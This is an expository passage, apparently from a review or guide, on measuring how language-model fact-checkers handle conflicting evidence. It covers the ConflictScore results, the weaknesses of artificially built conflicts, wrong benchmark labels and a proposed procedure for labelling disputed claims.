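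However, the first sentence is true, so a bad score does not mean that a text is wrong. The method gives every document the same weight, whether it is out of date, unreliable or a copy. Merging W2 and W3 into W1 would raise CS-R from 0.4 to 0.67 without changing the evidence. For fact-checking, the score makes most sense after the system has removed copies and apparent conflicts, and only as a measure of disclosure.

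In a test on 2,293 examples from five existing datasets, the method found 90.1% of the conflicts when using Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 98.0% of the conflicts it reported were real. Results were similar with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

They then had three models write reports from 100 sets of contradictory web pages. Asking for balance made little difference. GPT-5.4-mini's CS-C was 0.513 with a plain prompt, 0.504 with a request for caution and 0.502 with detailed rules about hedging and naming sources. The method may be part of the reason. When a report attributes each view to its source, the method can split it into statements such as "A reports X", and other documents may contradict each of these even though the report as a whole is balanced.

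The conflict signal was more useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the researchers showed models the conflicts behind their first answers and let them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only asked it to consider the evidence carefully. Where the method had found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

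### Artificial and natural conflicts

The high precision of ConflictScore is partly due to its test data. For four of the five datasets, the researchers made examples without conflict by combining a supporting document with random documents about other questions, which are easy to recognise as irrelevant. In the fifth, ConflictingQA, the documents are real web pages on disputed questions. It has only 79 examples without a conflict, but Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly reported a conflict in 13 of them (16%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 23 (29%), compared with 2% and 5% across all five datasets.

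Artificial conflicts can also reverse a ranking of models. Xu also tested the same four models on examples made by joining contradictory sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles. Of the four, gpt-oss-120b wrongly picked a side most often on AVeriTeC claims but least often on the Wikipedia examples, where it did so in 24% of cases.

Real evidence is often less clear than evidence in artificial tests. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 5,490 pairs of fact-checked claims and evidence, most of it found by web search. Half of the search results took no clear stance or were insufficient to judge the claim, whereas artificial datasets are built on the assumption that the evidence is always sufficient. Conflicts between the evidence and a model's memory were also much rarer than in artificial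 data. In one artificial dataset, 97% of the supporting evidence contradicted Llama 3.1 8B's answers from memory.

Generated conflicts may also be faulty. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o insert conflicts to build part of the test for ConflictRAG, and found that 91 of 100 sampled conflicts were correct. They based their main conclusions on other data because the insertions could leave telltale traces. Yang and colleagues reduced one risk by taking the correct answers from the original datasets and using GPT-5 only to write conflicting evidence or add dates.

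A builder needs both kinds of test. The matched Norvane cases can show what causes an error, but not how often it occurs in practice. To measure that, the builder can run both searches on real claims and keep the claims on which the sources disagree, much as CONFACT did with web pages and ContraNote does with disputed posts. If 5% of claims have conflicting evidence, the builder would need to check about 4,000 to find 200 conflicts.

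### When the answer key may be wrong

For natural conflicts, someone has to decide which source is right, and the reference labels may contain errors. *ConflictScore* examined 50 cases in which its method disagreed with the reference label and found that the label was wrong in 28. Some of these labels had once been correct but were out of date.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, checked the labels of 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. Four language models judged each example, and three further model-based checks assessed the reasoning wherever a verdict differed from the label. Two people then reviewed each of the 344 examples that remained. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases, and attributed only the other 68 to model errors. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a small specialised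 verifier, fell from second place to fifth among nine.

This procedure saves a lot of work, but it finds a wrong label only if at least one model disagrees with it. An outdated label would survive if all the models gave the same outdated answer. Reviewing only a verifier's errors also inflates its score, because some of the answers counted as correct may match wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows the size of this effect in image recognition. Accepting additional correct answers raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5% on one set of images. On another set, where the new scoring also removed credit for naming things absent from the picture, the score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the verdicts counted as correct, without seeing the verifier's answers.

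Claims with conflicting evidence need a stricter labelling rule, because the usual reference may be one of the conflicting sources. A label taken from Wikipedia will tend to favour DBpedia, which is built from it, and Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia also contradicts itself in places. The label should come from a source that neither the graph nor the retrieved pages depend on, preferably the original record, and state the date on which it was true. For Norvane, the source could be the company register on 10 April 2026. A register can also lag behind events, so for a change made in the past few weeks the annotator should also look for the board's decision or ask the company.

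Two people should label each case separately, using the same written rules, and record the source they relied on. They will sometimes disagree, as Xu's two reviewers did when they gave the same label to only 10 of 20 claims. A case the reviewers cannot settle should be labelled "conflicting evidence" only if both sides have credible evidence and nothing available decides between them. If the reviewers read the claim differently, the claim is ambiguous and belongs in a separate group.

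The tester can then report how much the disputed labels affect the measured accuracy. Suppose that 10 of 200 cases remain in dispute, and the verifier is right on 114 of the other 190. Its accuracy is 57% if all ten disputed cases count as errors and 62% if they all count as correct. The sampling margin of 7 points or more is in addition to that range.
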